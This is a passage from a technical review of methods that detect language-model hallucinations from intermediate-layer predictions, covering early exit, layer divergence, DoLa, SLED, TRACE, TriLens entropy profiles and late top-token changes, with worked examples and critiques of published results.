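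Schuster and colleagues offer a second guarantee, which compares outputs with reference answers. It limits how much worse the early output can be than the full model's output, but it doesn't limit the full model's own errors. In one of their examples, a summary produced with a lower threshold differed more from the full model's summary but was closer to the reference. Disagreeing with the last layer therefore doesn't always make an output worse, as the overturned image classifications had already suggested.

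More recent work judges exits by correctness. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that an early layer can be highly confident in a wrong class. They train a small network on labelled examples to produce a reliability score, g, from a layer's class probabilities and its position. The system exits when g times the highest class probability reaches a threshold, which it adjusts during use. Training lowers g on examples where the exit performs badly, while a penalty keeps g above 0.5 for at least a chosen share of examples. The scale of g therefore depends on that share, and a g of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of being correct. The score also uses only one layer at a time, so it can't show whether a change between layers signals an error.

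Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, study errors caused by misleading material in the prompt, such as wrongly labelled examples. Belrose and colleagues had found that with such examples, the accuracy of three small models peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. Wynn and colleagues therefore let the model exit as soon as it is confident enough, and if no layer qualifies, they discard the added material and use the model's answer without it. They choose the threshold with the following loss:

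loss = error(early exit with context) − error(full model without context)

With errors scored as 0 or 1, the loss is 1 if the context turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. When the context was misleading, early exit was more accurate than the full model over a wide range of thresholds on most of the classification datasets. At some thresholds, early exit also kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from helpful context.

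Unlike a test of agreement, this loss depends on the true label, but it still fails to detect hallucinations that come from missing knowledge. If the model gives a false answer both with and without the context, the loss is 0, however early or late the answer settled.

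## Divergence between intermediate and final predictions

Kaya and colleagues' confusion score added up how far each internal prediction lay from an image network's output. For a language model, the logit lens can take the place of the trained classifiers, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can take the place of the absolute differences. A detector can then compare each layer either with the output or with the next layer:

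D_l = JSD(p_l, p_L)

R_l = JSD(p_l, p_(l+1))

D_l measures how far the prediction after layer l is from the final one, and R_l measures how much the next layer changes it. The two invented trajectories from the first section give these values:

| Layer l | Steady: D_l | Steady: R_l | Late change: D_l | Late change: R_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.021 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.206 | 0.005 |
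| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The two measures are identical at layer 3, because the next layer is the output, but they differ at earlier layers. In the late-change case, D_l grows as B gains probability, while R_l stays close to zero until the last step. A detector that sums D_l therefore counts the disagreement with the output at every layer (0.624 in total, against 0.222 in the steady case), while one that sums R_l counts the switch only once (0.253 against 0.055).

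Lens errors also affect D_l and R_l differently. Suppose the lens adds the same error to one token's score at every layer except the last, where it gives the model's exact output. This error affects D_l at every earlier layer. It largely cancels in R_l before the final step, because both distributions share it, but appears in full at the final step, where only one distribution has it. A large R_l just before the output is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless a second lens also shows it.

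### What one step measures

R_l has a simple interpretation when the step is small, as Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, which is also their name for R_l. Let δ(v) be the amount by which the next layer changes the logit of token v, and ε(v) the resulting change in its probability. Expanding the two KL terms of the divergence around p_l, the parts proportional to ε cancel, since the changes in probability must add up to zero. The squared parts remain:

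JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ ε(v)² / p_l(v)

For small changes, the softmax function gives ε(v) ≈ p_l(v) [δ(v) − δ̄], where δ̄ is the average logit change weighted by p_l. Substituting this gives

R_l ≈ ⅛ Σ p_l(v) [δ(v) − δ̄]²

The approximation is one eighth of the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. For the first step of the late-change case, it gives 0.0050, and the exact value is 0.0051. For the last step, which is large, it gives 0.28, and the exact value is 0.243.

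If a layer raises every logit equally, the variance is zero, as it should be, since the probabilities don't change. The weighting also gives changes to improbable tokens little effect. If a layer raises the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 by 3, the token's probability rises about twentyfold, to 0.002, but the divergence is only 0.0005. The same increase for a token at 0.3 raises its probability to 0.90 and gives a divergence of 0.20. A layer could therefore begin to retrieve the correct answer with almost no effect on R_l, which would become large only once the answer was already fairly probable.

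If a fair coin toss decides whether a token is drawn from p_l or p_(l+1), the exact divergence R_l is the average amount of information that the token provides about which distribution it came from. When the two distributions have no tokens in common, a single token is enough to identify its source, and the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2.

### Why the start and end do not determine the total

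A detector could also add up R_l over all layers as a measure of total revision. Ying and colleagues derive a lower limit for this sum from two facts. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a true distance, so the direct distance from the first distribution to the last can't exceed the length of the path between them. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares. For a trajectory with n steps, it follows that

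Σ R_l ≥ JSD(p_first, p_L) / n

In the steady case, the divergence between the first and last distributions is 0.148. With three steps, the total must be at least 0.049, and it is 0.055. If the prediction had stayed the same from layer 1 and then jumped to the same output in one step, the total would have been 0.148. A trajectory that moves from A to B and back to A could have a large total with no net change.

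For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so ten equal steps in the same direction add up to about a tenth of the divergence from a single jump of the same total size. The sum therefore depends on how abrupt the revisions are as well as how large, and a deeper model may score lower because it spreads the same change over more layers.

### Names and dates in LLaMA-7B

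A large late divergence can accompany a correct answer. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked the 32-layer model LLaMA-7B to name the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year of the award. The model correctly answered Wole Soyinka and 1986. D_l was still extremely high in the upper layers at the tokens of the name and the year, but it became very small from the middle layers on at function words such as "was" and "the" and at phrases copied from the question.

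Chuang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in about 3,250 examples from a dataset that marks the names in each sentence. They used teacher forcing, which means the model processes supplied text instead of generating its own, and recorded the layer where D_l was largest for each token. D_l was largest at layer 0, the starting embedding, for 36% of the tokens in names and 76% of the others. It was largest at layer 20 or later for 59% of the tokens in names and 22% of the others. Names therefore resemble the late-change case more often than other words do.

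The supplied text makes the comparison noisy, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may predict a name where the text has an ordinary word, or the reverse. The count also records where the divergence peaks but not how high it is, and it does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Still, it shows that a fixed threshold on late divergence would mostly select names and dates, which are also where many factual errors occur. A detector might therefore point to the risky words in a text but be unable to tell a correct name from an invented one.

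### How DoLa uses the divergence

Chuang and colleagues interpreted the late movement at names and dates as factual knowledge entering the prediction. They based a decoding method on this idea, which means that DoLa changes the model's choice of token instead of flagging errors. At each token, DoLa selects the layer M with the largest D_l from a range of candidate layers and gives each token the score

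score(v) = ln [p_L(v) / p_M(v)]

It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. Otherwise it could choose an implausible token just because that token's tiny probability had grown many times over across the layers.

One example in the DoLa paper is a question about the capital of Washington State. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 both at layer M and in the output, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3, ordinary decoding chooses Seattle. DoLa gives Seattle a score of ln 1 = 0 and Olympia a score of ln 6 = 1.79, so it chooses Olympia, which is correct. But it would favour a false answer just as strongly if the upper layers had raised that answer's probability instead. DoLa relies on the prediction at layer M being plausible but less factual than the output.

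The main results come from the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Chuang and colleagues scored the models by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and DoLa raised this score by 12 to 17 percentage points. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning about facts, DoLa raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

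These gains support the assumption less than they seem to. In the 33-billion-parameter model, DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score still improved because the model replied "I have no comment" to 8% of the questions, down from 38%. When the same models had to choose the true answer from a list, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the smallest model but only from 30.8% to 31.1% in the largest. It fell slightly in the 33-billion-parameter model.

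Chuang and colleagues also replaced layer M with the starting embedding, which holds no information about the question beyond the preceding token. Accuracy on the lists still rose to 31.6% in the smallest model, so most of the gain from contrasting layers did not depend on finding a late change. In GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, the method lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 22.2% on a test with four possible continuations of a news text, where guessing would give 25%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model has learned too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

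### The problem of sign

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so a change from a false answer to a true one gives the same value as the reverse. In the late-change case, it is 0.243 whether A or B is correct. DoLa treats such a change as knowledge entering the prediction, but a detector that uses divergence as a risk score treats it as a sign of error, as Kaya and colleagues' confusion score did for images.

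Whether correct or incorrect answers have the higher divergence depends on what the late changes usually do for a given set of questions. If they mostly replace a common word with a retrieved fact, correct answers will have the higher divergence, and a detector that treats high divergence as a sign of hallucination will have an AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65. But a researcher who decides whether to reverse it after seeing the test labels can never report less than 0.5, so that decision has to be based on separate data.

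The direction of the effect can also vary with depth. When Ying and colleagues disrupted the responses given to Llama 3.1 8B as input but left the problems unchanged, R_l fell in the middle layers and rose substantially in the last few. An average over all layers would have mixed these opposite effects. Late divergence also doesn't have a stable relation to difficulty. In their tests, it rose with difficulty on a mathematics benchmark but fell with difficulty on a spatial-reasoning one.

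### Whether later layers are more truthful

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* that methods contrasting layers often assume the final layer is the most reliable. Their method chooses the lower layer by its entropy instead of its distance from the output, but it still relies on trends across depth because it extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. He, Takase and colleagues (2025) also use these trends in *DeLTa*, which applies linear regression to the logits across layers, and report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

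*SLED* (2024) tries to use knowledge already stored in the model, without outside references or further training. It refines the output using a weighted average of the distributions from all layers, so earlier layers can shift the prediction away from that of the final layer.

*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes a case where this divergence reveals an error. A customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each, with a 10% discount for four or more. After writing "6 x 10", a model may continue with "=", a common pattern in arithmetic, and omit the discount. Many intermediate layers instead ranked "x" first, which leads to the correct calculation, 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54. A detector that flags disagreement between intermediate layers and the output would have caught this error, but a method that favors tokens whose probability rises in the late layers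 would have reinforced it.

Rashtchian and Juan, two of SLED's developers, report that it improved accuracy in Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral models, by up to 16% on two difficult datasets. The method needs some adjustment for each model. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) updated it for newer models and chose two of its settings by trying different values on mathematics problems. In the same study, SLED still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. The answer correctly stated that the games are for athletes with disabilities but missed that Blue has a disability, a fact that reweighting the layers can't supply if no layer contributes it.

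Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that layers have no fixed order of truthfulness. TRACE scores candidate answers at every layer by the average log probability of their tokens under the logit lens. On one TruthfulQA question, the true answer led in Qwen3-14B at every layer from 0 to 39, and the false answer "21 years old" overtook it only in the final output. On a question about a person's birthplace, the correct answer, Vestfold, was strongest in the earliest layers and then steadily fell relative to Oslo. In a third case, the true answer took the lead at an intermediate layer, but several false answers still scored close to it, and the final output favoured one of them.

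With two candidates, the scores can only move in favour of one or the other. With three or more, even a signed measure of movement may be insufficient. Ranade gives an example in which one set of scores is (3, 2, 1) and another is (2, 3, 1). Any blend of the two has the form (3 − w, 2 + w, 1), and no value of w makes the third candidate win. TRACE therefore first estimates the number of directions in which the scores vary across layers:

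d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here the λ_j are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the candidates' relative scores vary together. If all the variation lies along one direction, d is 1. When d is higher, TRACE searches for the layer with the sharpest ranking and uses that ranking if the output is sufficiently uncertain. Otherwise it may move the final scores towards or away from a second summary of the trajectory, depending on whether that summary supports the leading candidate.

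With the same settings throughout, TRACE improved accuracy in all 45 combinations of 15 models and three benchmarks, by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is considerable evidence that no single direction of correction suits every question, although it comes from one preprint and a test that supplies the candidate answers. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from recovered knowledge. In six of the models, TRACE can fall back on scores from the starting embedding, where each token's score depends only on the token before it. Those scores can't reflect a fact retrieved in response to the question, so differences between the candidates' scores must come from their wording.

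One of Ranade's examples also shows that whether a late change looks like an error or a correction depends on the benchmark's labels. The question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both tequila cocktails. The benchmark answer is "yes", which the last layers replace with "not both drinks". Ranade counts this as a late error, but a gin and tonic contains no tequila, so the change arguably moved the model towards the truth.

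### When a threshold can work

A threshold on raw divergence is easiest to justify when the errors have a known cause that acts late in the network. A sudden late divergence then has a plausible explanation, and we know in advance whether higher divergence indicates an error. Kaya and colleagues studied one such case, a backdoored image classifier. Misleading examples in a prompt may have a similar effect.

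For ordinary factual questions, the threshold must be set using labelled answers from the same model, decoded with the same lens. The scale of R_l changes even as a single model trains. Ying and colleagues found that average R_l in the middle layers of OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.013 before training to 0.093 at the end of pretraining. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics solutions, the average fell by 22% on one mathematics benchmark and 17% on another. A threshold chosen before such fine-tuning would flag fewer answers afterwards, even if the error rate stayed the same.

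The answers should also be similar in form, ideally with the detector reading the first token of a name or date in each. A single threshold applied to every word of a response would mostly separate names from function words. Averaging over the response avoids that but can dilute the signal. In a twenty-token sentence with a two-token false name, most of the average comes from tokens that have no bearing on whether the name is right. The differences were spread more widely in the long solutions that Ying and colleagues studied, where the top 5% of tokens accounted for only about 8% of the gap between responses.

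A threshold on raw divergence alone can't detect hallucinations reliably when late layers correct some answers and corrupt others. A classifier with a separate weight for each layer can learn to treat divergence as a sign of a correct answer at one layer and of a hallucination at another, but a single layer's weight still can't distinguish corrections from corruptions at that layer. The classifier also has to outperform one trained on the entropy of the same distributions, because predictions that change a lot in late layers were often uncertain to begin with.

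## Entropy and probability profiles across layers

Entropy describes each layer by itself, without comparing it with the output or with the next layer. The two invented trajectories from the first section have these entropies:

| Layer | Steady case | Late-change case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.081 | 1.081 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 1.030 |
| 3 | 0.635 | 0.938 |
| 4 (output) | 0.392 | 0.392 |

The two cases have equal entropy at the output, but at layer 3 the late-change case has higher entropy than the steady one. Exponentiating an entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it. By this count, layer 3 has about 1.9 tokens in the steady case and 2.6 in the late-change case, and both outputs have about 1.5. A detector can take the whole profile as input and learn from labelled answers at which layers high entropy is associated with errors.

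### What shapes an entropy profile

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy tracks the number of candidate tokens in real models. At each layer, they counted how many of the most probable tokens it took to reach 60% of the total probability. Changes in this count from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy, depending on the model. A rise in entropy therefore usually means that more tokens share most of the probability.

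In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually declines, while in Llama models it starts low, rises and stays high through a long middle stretch, then falls near the end. Ali and colleagues also skipped selected layers while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. A rise in entropy can therefore be a necessary step towards a correct answer, and a detector that treated every rise as a sign of hallucination would often be wrong.

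The profiles also depend strongly on the kind of text. Ali and colleagues used a simple classifier that compares each profile with the most similar ones. It could tell whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or identifying its main idea, with an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.98, and it separated poems, scientific pieces and chat logs about equally well. But its AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.74 when separating right from wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A detector trained on a mixture of tasks could therefore score well by recognising the tasks on which the model often fails. The MMLU experiment also compared the profiles with random guessing instead of output entropy, so it is unclear how much the earlier layers contributed.

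### How TriLens works

Yang and colleagues use three entropies per layer in TriLens. The detector runs the model once over a question and a supplied answer. At every layer it takes the attention output a_l, the feed-forward output m_l and the hidden state h_l, and decodes each of them with the logit lens. It computes the entropy of each decoded distribution and discards the distribution itself. Joining the results across all L layers gives a vector of length 3L:

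f = (H(a_1), H(m_1), H(h_1), …, H(a_L), H(m_L), H(h_L))

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so f contains 96 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the hidden state of a single layer. A classifier converts f into a risk score. Yang and colleagues tried a linear classifier and a small neural network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units.

The method uses the outputs of both the attention and feed-forward modules because the two may disagree. If the context and the stored facts support the same token, both decoded distributions should become sharper in later layers. If the supplied answer is false, the feed-forward modules may retrieve the true token while the text contains a different one, and entropy could rise again.

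Yang and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models from 2024 and four question-answering datasets. HaluEval pairs questions with correct and hallucinated answers, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passages don't answer, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and the version of TriviaQA used here has no passages. They used the existing labels for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 and constructed labelled examples for the other two. They sampled 10,000 items per dataset, half of them hallucinated, then trained on 80% and tested on the rest.

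The table gives the AUROC of TriLens with the neural network, followed by that of SAPLMA, a single-layer probe that also uses a small neural network:

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.928 / 0.812 | 0.927 / 0.741 | 0.943 / 0.833 | 0.911 / 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.905 / 0.773 | 0.906 / 0.702 | 0.924 / 0.769 | 0.810 / 0.830 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.914 / 0.732 | 0.917 / 0.704 | 0.943 / 0.777 | 0.886 / 0.759 |

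SAPLMA beats TriLens only with Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. TriLens also beats ICR Probe, a classifier trained on how each layer updates the residual stream, in all 12 combinations, by an average of 12.1 points. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy, which use only the model's output, reach at most 0.75, but neither is trained on labelled answers.

Comparing the full profile with the entropy of h_l at a single layer is a better way to judge what the profile adds. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the best single layer was the last, where this entropy is that of the output. That entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.834, and adding the other 95 numbers raised the score by only about 0.05. On HotpotQA the last layer was again the best, and the full vector raised the score from 0.864 to 0.943.

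On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, no single layer scored above 0.76 in any model, so TriLens's scores of over 0.9 came from combining many weak signals. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layers on these datasets were the second and third of 42. Decoding is unreliable that early. The answers were also supplied, so the entropy there may reflect their wording more than any difficulty in settling on a prediction.

### Where the gain from three entropies comes from

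The neural network averaged 0.868 across the 12 combinations when it used only the hidden-state entropies, and 0.909 when it used all three entropies per layer. Adding either the attention or the feed-forward entropies to the hidden-state entropies helped in every combination, and using all three was always best. The attention entropies helped more than the feed-forward entropies in Gemma 2. In Llama 3, they helped more on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, while the feed-forward entropies helped more on HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

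The larger number of inputs doesn't explain the gain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the hidden-state entropies three times to match the full vector's length, the linear classifier's score didn't change. When they compressed the full vector to L numbers, it still did better than the hidden-state entropies alone.

Another control makes the gain harder to interpret, because it shows that most of the improvement came from decoding isolated attention and feed-forward updates, which are not predictions. Adding the separate entropies of these updates raised the linear classifier's average AUROC from 0.814 to 0.878. Adding the entropy of the state between the two modules raised it only to 0.833, although that state is an actual intermediate state of the model and its decoded distribution is an interim prediction. The proposed conflict between the modules also has little direct support, since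 adding the divergence between their decoded distributions at each layer changed the average AUROC by only 0.001.

Small differences between methods may not be reliable. The neural network with all three entropies averaged 0.909 in the main experiments but 0.869 in the control experiments, although Yang and colleagues describe the protocol as the same. Random seeds changed the main results by far less than this 0.04 gap.

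TriLens performed fairly well when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its mean AUROC across these dataset pairs was 0.848, compared with 0.907 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Its AUROC was at least 0.79 on every pair, while ICR Probe averaged 0.738 and SAPLMA 0.678. All four datasets consist of short questions with supplied answers, so these results don't show how well TriLens would transfer to long answers that a model writes itself.

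### Entropy compared with divergence

Yang and colleagues also trained the same classifiers on the divergence between each layer and the output, the D_l of the previous section. The entropy scores match those of Llama 3 8B almost exactly, so the test appears to cover only that model:

| Classifier and dataset | Divergences | Three entropies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
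| Neural network, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.854 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Neural network, HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| Neural network, TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Linear, HaluEval | 0.679 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Linear, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.719 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| Linear, HotpotQA | 0.811 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Linear, TriviaQA | 0.838 | 0.870 | 0.871 |

In every comparison, a classifier does better with the three entropies than with the divergences, which measure how far each layer is from the output. Adding the divergences to the entropies barely changes the results on these answers.

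The comparison somewhat favours entropy, because TriLens uses three numbers per layer and the divergences provide only one. When the neural network was given only the entropies of the hidden states, it scored 0.871 on HaluEval, 0.898 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.912 on HotpotQA and 0.854 on TriviaQA. These scores are still higher than those from the divergences on the first three datasets, but slightly lower on TriviaQA.

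Yang and colleagues attribute the divergences' low score on HaluEval to early convergence. The intermediate layers already agree with the output, so the divergence is close to zero for both correct and hallucinated answers. For example, an answer with the distribution (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) at every layer and one with (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) at every layer would both have zero divergence, but their entropies would be 0.39 and 1.08.

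This can be only part of the explanation. If all layers had fully converged, their entropies would be identical, and the profile would add nothing to the output's entropy. But the most informative single layer on HaluEval was the eleventh of 32, so the layers must still differ in ways that help detect hallucinations.

### Layer-wise usable information

TriLens needs labelled answers for training. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, proposed a score that needs neither labels nor an answer. It measures how much a passage helps the model predict the wording of a question about it. For a question with T tokens q_1 to q_T and a passage C, the score LI is

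H_l(Q|C) = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p_l(q_t | q_1, …, q_(t−1), C)

I_l = H_l(Q|∅) − H_l(Q|C)

LI = Σ I_l

The symbol ∅ means the passage is missing, and the last sum runs over all layers. H_l is the average surprisal of the question's actual tokens, although Kim and colleagues call it an entropy. If a token has a probability of 1/8 without the passage and 1/2 with it, its surprisal falls from 3 bits to 1, so the gain is 2 bits. A low total suggests the passage has little to do with the question and may not contain the answer.

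Kim and colleagues tested the score on three datasets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, using Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. It separated the two groups better than output entropy, the same measure at the last layer alone, or semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The second run needs only the short question, so the two runs together take 1.01 to 1.16 times the computation of a single run. But the datasets label questions by whether the passage contains the answer, so an unanswerable question counts as one to detect even when the model correctly declines to answer and therefore hasn't hallucinated.

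The score also depends heavily on the instruction in the prompt. One example uses a story about a fish named Asta. Without an instruction, the answerable question "What was the name of the fish?" scores −6.8, and the unanswerable "Were they excited?" scores −7.7. With the instruction "Is this answerable?", they score 0.2 and −0.4. The answerable question scores higher both times, but adding the instruction raises both scores by about 7, while the two questions differ by less than 1. Over 100 examples from one dataset, the average gap between answerable and unanswerable questions ranged from 0.001 to 0.184, depending on the instruction. A threshold would therefore work only for a fixed prompt format.

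One experiment comes closer to detecting hallucinations. When the prompt included the question "Are you certain about the answer?", the average score for answerable questions was 0.47 when the model answered correctly and 0.02 when it answered wrongly. For unanswerable questions, the average was 0.51 when the model declined and −0.06 when it made up an answer. These averages over 100 examples don't show how much the groups overlap.

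Kim and colleagues argue that the sum over all layers is necessary, partly because it detected factual hallucinations better than single-layer probes. On SQuAD, the sum was 74.8% accurate, compared with 51.8% for a probe on the last layer and 26.1% for one on the first. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the sum reached 55.9%, the last layer 55.2% and the first layer 17.0%. The first-layer results are suspicious because, in a task with two classes, reversing every prediction would turn 17% into 83%. The sign may have been chosen wrongly, so these results are weak evidence that the first layer lacks the information.

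### Which tokens compete

Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability. If A and B swap probabilities in the first three layers of the steady case, B leads with 0.80 at layer 3 and A leads with 0.90 at the output. The entropy at every layer stays the same, but the divergence between layer 3 and the output rises from 0.01 to 0.36. An entropy profile also can't distinguish harmless competition between two spellings of the same name from competition between two different people.

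Tracking the model's eventual output token across layers recovers part of this information. *LLM Microscope* combines each layer's entropy with the output token's rank, its surprisal −ln p_l, and whether it is among the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the total probability. At layer 3, A has a surprisal of 0.22 in the steady case and 2.12 after the swap.

The study trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on these features from all layers. Unlike TriLens, it used answers the models generated themselves, and GPT-4o judged the TriviaQA answers against reference answers. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. In the three models with available tuned lenses, switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

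On TriviaQA, entropy and surprisal at the final layer were the most important features in every model, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than classifiers that used only the final one. The earlier layers supply many more features, and the predictions at the last few of them are often close to the output, so this result alone doesn't show that how the prediction changes across layers matters. *LLM Microscope* also trained classifiers on the divergence between the decoded states before and after each feed-forward module. These scored 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU, below the classifiers with entropy and the other token features in every model.

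If the possible answers are known in advance, a detector can track all of them across layers. Lee and Yoshinaga did this in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, a non-peer-reviewed paper from a Japanese conference in March 2026. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and at each layer they tracked six groups of tokens: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect", each with its variants in capitalisation and spacing. They describe the values as probability mass, but their formula averages the logits in each group, so the values also change when all logits rise equally, even though the probabilities stay the same.

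A small neural network used these values to predict whether a statement was true. The dataset had 6,084 statements on six subjects, and each test used a subject that was absent from training. Accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 90.7% or slightly above, depending on the model. SAPLMA was more accurate in five of the six models, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where the token groups reached 90.7% and SAPLMA 90.5%, but the model's own answers were already right 90.0% of the time. The gain over the model's own answers was large only in Llama 3.2 1B, from 50.8% to 73.9%.

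On average, the opposing group fell far down the ranking when a model was right and stayed closer to the top when it was wrong. The group's rank also varied more between statements when the model was wrong. Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the affirmative groups tended to rise first whether or not the statement was true. A model that correctly answers "False" therefore often ranks "True" higher in earlier layers.

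## Late changes of the top token

The simplest way to read a prediction trajectory is to record only the top-ranked token after each layer, without its probability. If false answers tended to become the top token only in the final layers, a detector could find them by counting how often the top token changes there.

### Measuring a change

Let v_l be the highest-ranked token after layer l, and v_L the output token. A detector can count how often the leader changes, or how many of the earlier layers already agree with the output:

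switches = Σ 1[v_l ≠ v_(l+1)]

agreement share = (1/(L − 1)) Σ 1[v_l = v_L]

Both sums run from layer 1 to layer L − 1, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third measure, prediction depth, is the layer of the last switch, as Baldock and colleagues defined it for images. In the steady case of the first section, the agreement share is 3/3, there are no switches, and the prediction depth is 1. In the late-change case, the agreement share is 0/3, and the only switch is at layer 4.

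The measures can rank longer trajectories differently. Suppose a model has eight layers, and B leads at the first seven and A at the last. This trajectory has one switch and an agreement share of 0/7. If A leads at layer 1, the lead alternates through layer 7, and A keeps it at layer 8, there are six switches but an agreement share of 4/7. The second trajectory looks riskier by the number of switches, while the first looks riskier by the agreement share and the position of the last switch.

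None of the three depends on the size of the top token's lead. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, that counts as much as if all the probability had moved from one token to the other.

### How often correct predictions change late

Gupta and colleagues define the "decision flip rate" as the share of top-ranked tokens at a given layer that differ from the model's output. They found that it falls with depth, but on some tasks the top token took many layers to settle. When Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions, its top-ranked option switched constantly. When it judged the sentiment of a text, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer. The top token would therefore often change late when the model correctly answered "negative", and might not change late at all when it wrongly answered "positive".

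*Darkness Visible* used the tuned lens to decode 204,800 tokens of ordinary text in a 12-layer model and recorded the layer at which the actual next token first became the top prediction. For 3.0% of tokens, including "second" in a phrase about the speed of light, this happened only at the last layer. The model predicted 39.0% of tokens correctly, so roughly one in 13 correct predictions emerged only at the last layer.

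Later layers also replaced about a sixth of the correct predictions formed earlier. The layer-by-layer figures add up to 46.9%, so the right continuation ranked first at some layer for that share of tokens. It remained first in the output for only 39.0%.

Newer and larger models also settle on a token late, as the section on early exit showed for Qwen3-8B. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to two models that answer spoken questions and measured how often the eventual output token was among the top three at each layer. In Kimi-Audio, this share was zero before layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it was about 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21 onward.

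Such base rates limit how useful a detector can be, even if late changes are more common in wrong answers. Suppose late changes occur in 20% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model gets one answer in ten wrong. Among 1,000 answers, 180 correct ones and 40 wrong ones would show a late change, so a detector that flagged every late change would raise a false alarm in 82% of the cases it flagged.

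### The same fact in different wordings

Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers about the same facts, which keeps the difficulty of the fact constant. They wrote several prompts for each type of fact in an existing dataset, more than 30,000 in all, and ran them through Llama 2 7B-chat. They selected facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear.

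For each pair, Jiang and colleagues followed three tokens through the layers: the correct token in the successful run, the correct token in the failed run, and the token that the model actually produced in the failed run. They used the logit lens to find how often each token ranked first or in the top five at each layer before the output. The table gives the share at the layer where it was highest, averaged over the types of fact:

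| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token, successful run | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct token, failed run | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Output token, failed run | 68.0% | 92.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these hallucinations occur because the model never retrieves the fact under that wording. In a minority of failed runs, the correct token ranked first at some layer but was later overtaken. The share of such runs could be higher than 31%, because the table counts only the best single layer.

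The same figures set a lower limit on how often the top token changed late. If the output token ranked first in at most 77.6% of successful runs at every earlier layer, then a different token ranked first just before the output in at least 22% of those runs. For failed runs, the limit is 32%. The true shares could be higher and further apart, but late changes were clearly common among correct answers too.

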